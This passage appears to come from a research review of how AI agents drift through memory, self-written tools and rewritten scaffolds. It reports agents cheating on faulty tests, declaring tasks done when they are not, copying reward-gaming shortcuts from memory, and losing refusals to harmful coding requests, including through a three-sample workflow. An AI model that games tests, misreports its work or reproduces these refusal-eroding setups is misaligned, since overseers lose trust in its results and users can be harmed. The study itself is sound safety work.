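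The same comparison in *ImpossibleBench* suggests the opposite. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the software tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%, so most of the cheating happened even without repeated submissions. This doesn't prove that cheating is a trained habit, because the agents had a terminal and could see the tests. Even an agent with a single submission could run them, see its code fail and revise. A cleaner experiment would stop the agent from running anything before its first submission.

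Other experiments vary what the context contains about success and failure. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents coding problems with one faulty test and a rule against cheating on it. With nothing else in the context, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated in 4 of 68 cases. When Vaid added one sentence to say that code passing the visible tests is accepted, it cheated in 30 of 68. When agents saw a cheat presented as their own earlier, accepted attempt, 72 of 84 cheated. Ozer and Nti found a smaller effect of the same kind in an exploratory analysis. In the three models that cheated in their main run, a prompt describing repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%.

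Vaid also tested whether the effect outlasts the context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem within the same conversation, and 70% cheated, against 32% of agents without that history. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the baseline. Most of the effect therefore disappeared with the conversation, which is what one would expect if the cause was in the state. (A memory store that saved the cheat itself might preserve more of it, and an agent that rewrites its own scaffold could build a way of gaming the score into its code.)

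Even so, the weights determine how strongly a given context affects behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Different companies' models differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the COBALT experiments compare versions of the same small model. In Qwen3 8B, Chen and colleagues counted 229 revisions that changed a program to fit a false test. After reinforcement learning on coding problems with correct tests, the count was 855, and the share of hard-coded answers had risen from about a third to about half. The trained model also wrote more correct programs that a revision could spoil, but its first-attempt success rate had risen only from 38.7% to 47.0%, which is too little to explain almost four times as many bad revisions.

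Adding false tests to the training data cut the count to 85. Over eight revisions, the model's success rate on the problems with false tests rose from 47.7% to 50.5%, whereas before it had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%. Its score on a separate set of ordinary problems fell by about half a point, perhaps because it had become too likely to reject valid criticism.

Developers can also unintentionally train a model to repeat behavior that the feedback loop produced. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini on the highest-scoring outputs from its feedback loops, then tested it on a new task with a single attempt and no feedback. In two of three training runs, the resulting model on rare occasions rewrote the function that calculated its reward. This never happened when the training examples came from single attempts. Companies that train new models on their agents' successful sessions could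 make the same mistake if they keep every session that scored well.

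## Memory carried from one task to the next

In Vaid's experiments, most of the extra cheating disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Developers build memory systems to preserve more of an agent's experience, and a single stored lesson can influence hundreds of later tasks.

### From finished task to stored lesson

Most of these systems record what the agent did, draw a lesson from the record, and store the lesson. When a new task arrives, they retrieve the few most relevant lessons and add them to the context.

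*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applied this loop to agents that use websites. The record of a task contains the user's instruction and, for each step, what the agent saw on the page and the action it took. A model reads the record and extracts workflows, which are routines likely to come up again. Given a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon, it should extract a routine for finding a product, with a blank labelled "product-name" in place of the cat food. Each step of a workflow describes the page, gives the reasoning and ends in an executable action. Workflows can build on each other. An agent that had stored a workflow for finding a place by name used it as the first part of a longer workflow for looking up the place's zip code.

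The method has two modes. In the offline mode, the system extracts all its workflows from a fixed set of examples beforehand, and the store does not change after that. In the online mode, the store starts empty, and the system adds new workflows after every task that a judge model labels a success.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general advice instead of routines, and draws it from failures as well as successes. After each task, the agent's underlying model reads the record of the attempt and labels it a success or a failure, without seeing the right answer. The model then writes up to three short lessons, with separate prompts for successes and failures, much as in *Routed Continual Learning*. The system stores the lessons with the original request and never merges or deletes anything.

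To find relevant lessons, the system compares the new request with the old ones. An embedding model turns each request x into a vector e(x), a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity between a new request x and a stored request x_i is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(x, x_i) = e(x) · e(x_i) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x_i)‖).

The system picks the k past tasks most similar to the current one (k = 1 by default) and copies their lessons into the agent's instructions. It also tells the agent to discuss, before each action, whether to use them. The model samples its answer y to task x from p(y | M(x), x), where M is the whole store and M(x) is the part retrieved for x, so most of the store has no effect on any given task.

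Relevance here means similar subject matter. A request to post a defamatory review resembles an earlier request to post an honest one, and a lesson about finding the review form helps with both. The judge doesn't correct for this, because its instructions are to check only whether the agent did what the user wanted.

The judge also makes many mistakes. On WebArena's shopping tasks, it labeled 72.7% of attempts correctly, so the store could contain advice based on failures it had mislabeled as successes. But when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate barely changed.

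### How much memory helps

Wang and colleagues tested their method on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working practice websites, including shops, a forum and a map. GPT-4 with workflow memory solved 35.5% of them. The best published agent without human-written help for these sites had solved 23.5%, but it also read the pages' underlying code. When they restricted that agent to the simpler page descriptions their own agent used, it solved only 15.0%. Their agent also did slightly better than a system with 14 workflows written by human experts, which solved 33.0%.

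Many WebArena tasks share a template, so an agent could do well by reusing one solution. To check for this, Wang and colleagues also tested the agents on a subset with one task from each template. The agent with workflow memory still did better, solving 33.2% of these tasks against 20.5% for the restricted agent.

The same method helped newer models much less. Ouyang and colleagues reran it on WebArena without the map tasks and compared it with their own method.

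| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

Workflow memory raised one model's score by 3.6 points and another's by 0.9, and lowered the third's by 0.9. One plausible explanation is that a newer model can already search an online shop without it. Ouyang and colleagues were comparing workflow memory, a rival's method, with their own, which is a reason for some caution, but they gave both methods the same retrieval and storage.

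ReasoningBank's gains are moderate and fairly consistent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, it raised the share fixed by Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.2% to 38.8% and by Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%. Storing lessons from failures also helped. Flash solved 46.5% of the shopping tasks with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. There is less evidence that lessons carry over between websites. On the 29 tasks that span several sites, Flash went from solving three to solving four.

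Memory also takes less compute than repeated sampling. ReasoningBank increased total token use by only about 4%, including the tokens for judging and for writing lessons, because the agent wasted fewer steps. In one example, a user asked for the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent gave the latest date in a table of recent orders, but with memory it followed a stored hint to check the full order history and found the right date.

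Adding more lessons can reduce the benefit of memory. On the shopping tasks, Flash solved 39.0% without memory, 49.7% with lessons from one past task, and 44.4% with lessons from four. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the extra lessons introduce conflicts or noise.

### Harmless memories and harmful requests

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether lessons from harmless tasks make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. The researchers gave seven models the two memory systems just described and kept the models' weights fixed. Agent Workflow Memory was the offline case, with a frozen store, and ReasoningBank was the online case, with a store that kept growing.

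The tests measure attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out, so a higher rate is worse. Despite the name, nobody tampers with the agent's memory. BrowserART has 100 harmful browser tasks, such as click fraud or creating a fake identity, and the web portion of Agent-SafetyBench has 657 test cases. For both, the agents built their offline memories from ordinary WebArena tasks. In SafeAgentBench, a simulated household, the agents learned from 269 harmless chores and then received 269 hazardous instructions.

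These are the attack success rates in the offline setting, before and after the agents received their memories:

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
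| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 rates rose. The average rise was about 12 points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 in the household.

The consistency across the seven models is more convincing than any single number. Claude's rise on BrowserART was six behaviours out of 100, and two independent samples of that size could easily differ by that much by chance. But if memory had no effect and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would rise on a given benchmark only about once in 128 tries.

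The weaker agents were already unsafe without memory, and memory made them somewhat more so. Qwen3-8B carried out 65 of BrowserART's 100 harmful behaviours with no memory at all, so most of its risk comes from elsewhere. The measurements are also less certain because GPT-4o judged all the outcomes, including its own. Zhao and colleagues report that its verdicts correlate strongly with those of human annotators, but a judge could still be biased towards the tidier plans that agents write when they have lessons to follow.

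In the online setting, attack success rose early and then stayed high. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless tasks, and its attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues rightly emphasise that it never recovered, but three points over that many tasks is a slow rise. One would expect something like this because the agents retrieved only three lessons at a time, so the context held about as much advice late in the run as early on.

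### Ruling out longer prompts

Lessons make the prompt longer, and models sometimes behave worse with long contexts regardless of the text's content. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and padded the agent's standard instructions to the same average length. They ran this control on five of the models in the online setting.

| Average attack success rate, five models | No memory | Lessons | Padding of equal length |
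|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| SafeAgentBench | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

The padding had almost no effect, so length doesn't explain the rise in attack success. The padding in the published example also urges the agent to carry out a plan and to try even when necessary items seem to be missing. If encouragement to finish the task were enough to raise attack success, the padding should have raised it too.

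The padding replaced both the lessons and the sentence that introduces them as helpful memories, so their effects can't be separated. Perhaps any text that follows that sentence would make an agent more compliant. Giving the agent irrelevant lessons, such as ones about date formats, after the same sentence would test this.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced Qwen3-32B's output. They combined the model's attention to each part with a measure of how sensitive the output was to that attention. The lessons had a strong influence throughout the model's layers, while the padding's influence faded in the later ones. This confirms that the model uses the lessons, but by itself it is only weak evidence about safety, since the model presumably uses them just as much when the request is harmless.

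Retrieving more lessons made the agents less safe. GPT-4o's attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose with the number retrieved, and Qwen3-14B did worse in the household with seven or nine lessons than with one or three. Ouyang and colleagues found that performance also peaks with lessons from a single past task, so developers may be able to gain some safety by retrieving fewer lessons without giving up usefulness.

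### What the lessons change

Three annotators read the cases in which an agent behaved safely without memory but unsafely with it, and assigned each case one main cause.

Some lessons recommend actions that are fine in most settings and dangerous in a few. One agent had a stored lesson about identifying and activating "key components", such as lights. When a user asked it to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent cited this lesson and planned to carry out the request. Zhao and colleagues call this sensitive execution.

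Other lessons, in the category of standard execution, are so generic that they apply to any task, such as advice to follow a sequence of steps. With that advice in its context, an agent that had to open a cabinet and break a window planned to do both.

In the remaining cases, the agent had been "safe" only because it failed to produce a usable plan, and the lesson fixed the format. Zhao and colleagues call this format recovery. In their published example, the agent worked out how to find an egg and throw it. Format recovery accounts for between 0% and 17% of the cases on BrowserART, depending on the model, and between 18% and 39% in the household setting.

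So part of the measured rise comes from agents completing tasks they used to fail. This is a real increase in risk, because a more capable agent can do more damage, but it isn't a loss of caution. The true share of the rise due to capability may be larger, because a generic procedure can also make an agent more capable, and the annotators had to choose one cause per case.

The case counts are also small. Claude's percentages on BrowserART are based on eleven cases: four of sensitive execution, six of standard execution and one of format recovery. Its rate in the online setting rose by only five points, from 17% to 22%, so around six other behaviours must have changed from unsafe to safe.

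### Storing refusals

A deployed agent will receive some harmful requests, and its memory will keep a record of how it responded. Zhao and colleagues simulated this with four models and ReasoningBank. They mixed 50 harmful tasks into the harmless ones and controlled what the memory kept from the harmful tasks.

When the store kept only records of completed harmful tasks, attack success kept rising. When it kept refusals instead, the rise largely disappeared, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues interpret this drop as over-refusal, meaning that the agents turned down requests they should have accepted. In the household setting, a store with both kinds of record produced results between the other two on both attack success and harmless-task success.

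Retrieval by similarity probably contributes to the refusal of harmless requests. If an agent stores a refusal to heat something dangerous in a microwave, a later request to heat soup may retrieve that refusal. *Membrane* (2026) describes a memory designed to address this problem. Each entry contains a reason to refuse a harmful request and the conditions under which a similar request would be acceptable, so the agent retrieves both together. The conditions are derived from a harmless counterpart to the request.

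### A coding agent that stopped refusing

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer test of lost caution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They started with an agent that refused almost everything and counted its refusals directly. They coined the term misevolution for cases in which an agent's self-improvement goes wrong in unintended ways, and they looked for it in memory as well as in self-written tools, workflows and retraining.

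In one study, a coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful software, using the RedCode-Gen benchmark, with and without those strategies in its context. Adding the strategies lowered the refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 20.6%.

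For a quarter of the requests, the agent with memory neither refused nor produced anything that counted as a successful attack. The 20.6% figure is therefore more relevant to concerns about working malware, while the sharp drop in refusals is better evidence that the agent's behaviour changed. Format recovery can't explain that drop, because the original agent was explicitly refusing.

It is less clear why strategies for fixing bugs would have this effect. They may make a request for malicious code look like a routine engineering task, which would mean the agent had accidentally written a jailbreak for itself. The result also comes from only one model on one benchmark. Zhao and colleagues ran their length control on other tasks, so that control can't rule out an effect of prompt length here.

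Shao and colleagues tried telling the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide independently. The refusal rate recovered to 66.9% and the attack success rate fell to 13.1%. Deleting the strategies would presumably work better, but the agent would also lose whatever it had learned from them about fixing bugs.

### Copying shortcuts that earned good ratings

Memory can also carry reward hacking from one session into later ones. If an agent stores its past actions with the ratings they received, it may repeat whatever scored well, including actions that the user or the agent's owner would not want.

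Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history of past actions and feedback, followed by a new query. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Across seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the average rate of unsafe answers was 71.8%. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without the history, no model gave an unsafe answer to any query.

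The drop to zero shows that the history caused the behaviour. But Shao and colleagues wrote these histories by hand, so 71.8% measures how often a model copies a bad shortcut that its memory appears to recommend, not how often an agent would accumulate such a memory on its own. With the "for reference only" warning, the models still copied the shortcut 51.4% of the time.

A smaller experiment let the memory build up by itself. A customer service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its safety remained stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The apparent cause in the logs was a single event between rounds 50 and 60, when the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

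Each test has only ten queries, so a single query moves the rate by ten percentage points and the exact shape of the curve means little. The log entry is more informative. An agent could pass a periodic safety test at round 50, and the result would not predict what it would do ten rounds later, because the cause had not yet happened.

### Newer models, longer histories

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, but more recent work suggests that capability alone doesn't fix the problem. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that learn from ordinary requests and then apply the lesson too widely. For example, a user asks an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, and the agent later acts on high-stakes tasks without asking first. Another user asks for kindness, and the agent starts to endorse incorrect work. On ImpossibleBench, the coding tasks that can't be passed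 without cheating, stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memory than weaker ones did.

In these cases the stored lesson can be accurate. The user did want to skip confirmation, but only for the clean-up. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of several hundred papers, makes the general point that legitimate information becomes unsafe when reuse gives it more persistence, authority or scope than it originally had. Filtering the store for harmful content would not catch this, because the harm comes from a condition missing from the stored lesson.

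Larger models do seem less prone to a narrower failure, which is trusting an outdated memory over a reliable source. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gave models an outdated note that contradicted an authoritative tool. The note reduced the accuracy of a model with 0.6 billion weights by 18 percentage points, while models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights followed the tool almost every time. Making the note look newer increased the harm to those larger models, which were apparently better at dismissing a memory when it was obviously stale. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, so the results may not apply to the ones that companies deploy.

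Real use also involves much longer and messier histories than 40 written cases. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) comes closer to real use by giving several agents the same stream of ordinary emails in the same order. The agents with retrievable memory committed more safety violations than one without. This is evidence that memory increases violations, but it can't show whether the danger grows as memories accumulate, because the topics of the emails also changed over time. To separate the effect of accumulation from that of topic, the researchers took snapshots of the memory after different numbers of emails and tested each snapshot on the same set of requests.

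Developers could apply the same method to their own products, using histories from real users. *The Memory Trap* lists such tests as future work. Its evidence comes mostly from one model family in fairly short scenarios designed to expose harm.

Repairing a faulty memory may be harder than finding the fault. An agent that follows a bad lesson produces new task records, and the system draws further lessons from those. Deleting the original entry leaves these later lessons in place, and Chen, Feng and colleagues found little research on tracing and removing them. Wiping the whole memory store would remove them, but it would also delete every useful lesson.

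## Agents that write their own tools and rewrite their scaffold

A model can ignore a stored lesson, which it receives as text, but a change to the scaffold's code takes effect regardless. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, compared the two kinds of change on real software faults. Their agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, sometimes declared a task finished when it had changed nothing or had not tested its change. A second model wrote a file of rules for the agent, the first of which forbade this, but on 20 tasks from an unfamiliar software project the number of such cases rose from three to six. When the second model could edit the scaffold's code, it added a check that prevents the task from ending until the agent has changed some code and run a test successfully, and the number fell to zero.

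The rise from three to six could be chance, but the fall to zero is easier to trust because the new code makes such an ending almost impossible.

The same power can remove a check. Memory changes what an agent knows, while a rewrite can also change what it is able to do and which checks apply to it. A new tool might let an agent look at images that it could not open before, and one deleted line might let it erase files without asking. (The scaffold usually manages the memory store too, so an agent that can rewrite its scaffold can change its memory as well.)

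### The rewriting loop

Most self-rewriting agents follow some version of this procedure:

1. Run the current agent on a batch of tasks and save the complete logs.
2. Have a model read the logs and look for failures that the scaffold caused.
3. Have the model propose a change and write the code for it.
4. Test the changed agent.
5. Keep the change or discard it, then start again from the resulting version.

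Write Σ_t for the scaffold after t rounds, Σ′ for the proposed version, and S(Σ) for the share of test tasks that the agent solves with scaffold Σ. The simplest rule for the last step is

Σ_{t+1} = Σ′ if S(Σ′) > S(Σ_t), and Σ_t otherwise.

The weights stay the same throughout. S is estimated from a limited number of attempts, so this rule will sometimes keep a version that was merely lucky. It will also keep a version that does well only on the test tasks.

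The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules but depended on its user to throw out the bad ones. They also describe the Gödel machine, a theoretical program from 2003 that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for ordinary software, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests.

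The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that modifies its own code. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, not just the best one. In each round, it picks some of them as parents, and each parent produces a modified version of itself. A version with a mediocre score can therefore become the ancestor of a good one. The agent cannot edit the procedure that maintains the archive and picks the parents, so only part of the system improves itself.

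### Writing tools during a live task

The Darwin Gödel Machine searches for better versions in advance, on a benchmark, so its developers can freeze the best one and test it before release. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moves the rewriting into the task. Its agent starts with only a command line. The instructions explain how to write a tool (any script the agent can run), and after every step a message prompts the agent to consider whether a new tool would help. There is no separate testing step, so the agent finds out whether a tool works by using it.

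Some of the tools are general. One edits files and warns the agent if the text to be replaced is missing, whereas the standard command reports success even when it has changed nothing. Other tools solve a single problem, such as a script that displays library catalogue records in readable form.

Xia and colleagues compared their agent with mini-SWE-agent, the simple scaffold they built it on, using the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified.

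| Model | Without tool writing | With tool writing | Average cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

The gains are modest, but they appear in all four models and cost almost nothing. By contrast, a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search cost about $22,000, according to its original paper. On a subset of 60 faults, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%. That gap is only seven faults, and Xia and colleagues took the Darwin Gödel Machine's score from earlier work instead of rerunning it, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

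The two approaches carry different safety risks. A scaffold that developers evolve in advance is a fixed program, so evaluators can examine it before release, but any flaw they miss will be present in every task. A tool that an agent writes during a task runs before anyone has reviewed it. Live-SWE-agent starts each task with only the command line, which limits a bad tool to one task. In a product that saved its tools for reuse, new tools would still run before review, and their flaws would carry over to later tasks.

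### Gains on familiar tasks and on new ones

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the rewriting loop easier to audit. GPT-5.4 solved the tasks, analysed the logs and edited the scaffold. The scaffold kept its prompt, tools, memory and other parts in separate files, so the loop could undo each edit separately. For every edit, the model had to predict which tasks the change would fix and which it might break. In the next round, the loop compared the predictions with the results and reversed edits that had not worked.

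Lin and colleagues evolved a scaffold over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, scored 71.9%. But the researchers evolved their scaffold on the same 89 tasks used to score it and reported the best version from the ten rounds. Both choices tend to inflate the final score.

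Lin and colleagues then tested the finished scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. It fixed 75.6% of the 500 faults, against 75.2% for the starting scaffold, a difference of two faults, and used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2, it raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points. They conclude that the scaffold contains general engineering experience. The Terminal-Bench 2 gains do show that the improvements aren't specific to GPT-5.4. But the three models were working on the same 89 tasks that had shaped the scaffold, so the gains can't show that the improvements help with unfamiliar work.

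In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) kept the tasks used to improve the scaffold separate from those used to test it. GPT-5.6 Sol started with a 49-line scaffold. In each of five rounds, it attempted 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, then read its own logs and rewrote the scaffold it was running on. Xu tested the result on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks and on five other benchmarks.

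The November preprint *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removed task scores from the loop. Its system, ELITE, proposes seven improvements to its own code and builds each one as a separate program. The model then reads the seven programs, decides which changes are compatible, and writes a new version that combines them. Automatic checks confirm only that the new version runs properly. Ren, Rong and colleagues also reran the Darwin Gödel Machine from the same starting agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model for both systems.

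| System | Test | Starting score | Final score | Did the search use results from these tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (rerun) | SWE-Bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 86.7% | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (rerun) | SWE-bench Verified, subset | 64.0% | 63.3% | No |
| ELITE | SWE-Bench Pro, same 60 tasks | 60.0% | 85.6% | No |
| ELITE | SWE-bench Verified, same subset | 64.0% | 73.3% | No |
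| Agentic Harness Engineering | Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% | 77.0% | Yes |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 75.2% | 75.6% | No |
| Xu's scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol | Held-out tasks, same five benchmarks | 55.7% | 60.6% | No |
| Xu's scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other benchmarks | 58.5% | 70.9% | No |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost 27 points on the tasks that guided its search and nothing on the other set of tasks. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, it gained 6 points on the other set, so the method doesn't always fail to transfer. Still, anyone who saw only the first row of the table would badly overestimate how much the agent had improved.

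ELITE's result is more surprising because it gained nearly as much on the 60 tasks without access to any of their scores, so it can't have fitted its code to those tasks. The starting agent must have had defects that a model could find just by reading the code. In the run that Ren, Rong and colleagues analysed most closely, the first accepted rewrite brought the score to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points.

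Xu's logs support the same explanation. The starting scaffold passed every command's output to the model in full, however long it was. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that involves searching a large collection of documents, 65 tasks crashed because the output exceeded the model's input limit. The evolved scaffold shortens long outputs, and the score rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four new benchmarks the average gain was 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. For GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all of the improvement came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. (GLM-5.3, another model in the study, was different: more than half of its gain came from tasks that it had previously answered wrongly.)

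These loops are therefore good at repairing a crude scaffold. Xu's evolved scaffold scored about the same as Codex, which human engineers wrote, on both sets of benchmarks. There is some evidence of gains beyond that level. Ren, Rong and colleagues ran ELITE once on mini-SWE-agent, a simple but established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The scaffold's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on the 60 tasks and by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified.

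Price is no longer much of an obstacle. The rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $45 with the DeepSeek model, and ELITE cost about $8. Both searches were smaller than the original $22,000 run, but an individual could easily afford either.

### Edits with side effects

A model that rewrites its own scaffold has to foresee what else the change will affect. *Agentic Harness Engineering* gives a rare measurement of this ability. GPT-5.4 was better at predicting what its edits would fix than what they would break. Of the tasks it expected an edit to fix, 33.7% were fixed, about five times the rate for random guesses. Of the tasks that an edit broke, it had predicted only 11.1%, about twice the rate for random guesses.

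Good edits also interfered with each other. When Lin and colleagues added the evolved memory, tools and control code separately to the starting scaffold, the three gains added up to 11.1 points. Using all the evolved parts together gained only 7.3 points, partly because several of them made the agent check the same work again.

The worst outcome in Xu's study came from GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than Sol. In its first rewrite, Luna added code that deletes older parts of the conversation when the context gets too long. This code sometimes deleted information the agent still needed, including the user's requests, and the agent then spent many steps trying to work out what to do. Luna read the logs, mistook the long runs for pointless repetition, and cut the amount of history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. Its average score fell from 46.5% to 37.2%. Xu's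 procedure didn't stop the decline because it accepts any version that runs, without comparing its score with the previous version's.

Sol made a similar mistake later, when Xu moved it to a new set of tasks. Its last update added a rule that made one category of older tasks impossible to complete, and its score on that benchmark fell from 47% to 38%. Xu had mixed some old tasks into the new ones to catch such damage, but none came from that category.

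Testing each change before accepting it helps, as long as the test covers what the change might break. Without its automatic checks, ELITE ended at 59.4%, slightly below where it had started. Shah and Kathrotia accepted an edit only if it did not worsen results on separate validation tasks and stayed within a token limit. Their agent improved from solving 2 of 40 held-out tasks to 16. A version that could rewrite everything without these checks solved 17, but used almost ten times as many tokens per task.

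These failures make the agent less useful, and a developer would notice most of them in the scores, but a lost safeguard may not affect the scores at all. A model that can rarely predict which ordinary tasks its edit will break is probably not much better at predicting which safety behaviours will change.

### Tools with security flaws

In their experiments on misevolution, Shao and colleagues tested directly whether self-made tools cause harm. They wrote 25 cases, each covering a different type of security flaw. The agent first received a harmless task, such as extracting an archive into a folder, and could write and save a tool for it. It then received a similar task in which security mattered. For example, the new archive might contain a file whose path leads outside the folder, so a tool that doesn't check file paths could overwrite a system file. They used a judge model to classify the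 agent's behavior as safe or unsafe from the log of the second task.

Shao and colleagues tested eight models and found an average rate of unsafe behaviour of 65.5%. Their introduction gives the rate as over 76%, but that figure is for GPT-4o alone, which had the highest rate at exactly 76% (19 of 25 cases). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, 56%, but it was also the judge, so it may have underestimated its own rate.

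In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, the saved tool contained the flaw. In the others, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, usually by leaving out a security check. Much of this may just be insecure programming, which doesn't require self-improvement. To measure how much saving and reusing a tool adds to the risk, researchers could give a second group of agents only the second task and have them write new code for it.

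Even without that comparison, reuse clearly spreads a flaw, because an agent that saves a careless script repeats the mistake each time it runs the script. A saved tool can also be safe in one setting and harmful in another. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removes personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of fields such as name and phone number. It later used the tool on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Like an overgeneral memory, the tool lacked a condition for when it should be used, but here the omission is in code that the agent may never read again.

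### Tools from strangers

An agent can also extend itself with code it finds online. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, producing 371 poisoned samples. They gave each sample to the agent as text and asked it to turn the project into a tool. A safe agent would notice the malicious code and refuse.

The widely quoted failure rate of about 93% is for Qwen3-235B, the best of six models, which refused 7.28% of the samples. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused 0.27%, or one sample out of 371.

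Refusals rose sharply when the prompt told the agent to assess the project's safety first and refuse if it found a problem. With this instruction, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% of the poisoned samples, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. So the models could often recognise the malicious code, but had not checked for it without the instruction. Judging whether the instruction is practical would also require knowing how often it makes agents refuse clean projects. Almost a third of the poisoned samples still got through, and an attacker needs only one. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful.

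### A workflow that overrides refusals

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues optimised the order in which an agent calls its model. They used AFlow, a program that searches possible workflows and keeps those that score well. The model was Qwen2.5-72B, and they tested it on short programming problems. The search began with a workflow that calls the model once and returns the answer. After 20 rounds, the best workflow called the model three times, then used a further step to choose among the answers.

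With this workflow, the refusal rate on RedCode-Gen, the benchmark of requests for harmful software, fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though nothing about the workflow looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step tended to select more detailed answers. In one case it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

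Repeated sampling can explain this result. Suppose each of three answers is a refusal with probability q, independently of the others, and the final step picks a refusal only if all three are refusals. The system then refuses with probability q³, which is 4.8% for q = 0.363, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, because some requests are much more likely than others to draw a refusal, so the three answers are not independent. Still, a model that refuses only some of the time loses most of that protection when the scaffold samples three answers and selects a refusal only if there is no alternative.

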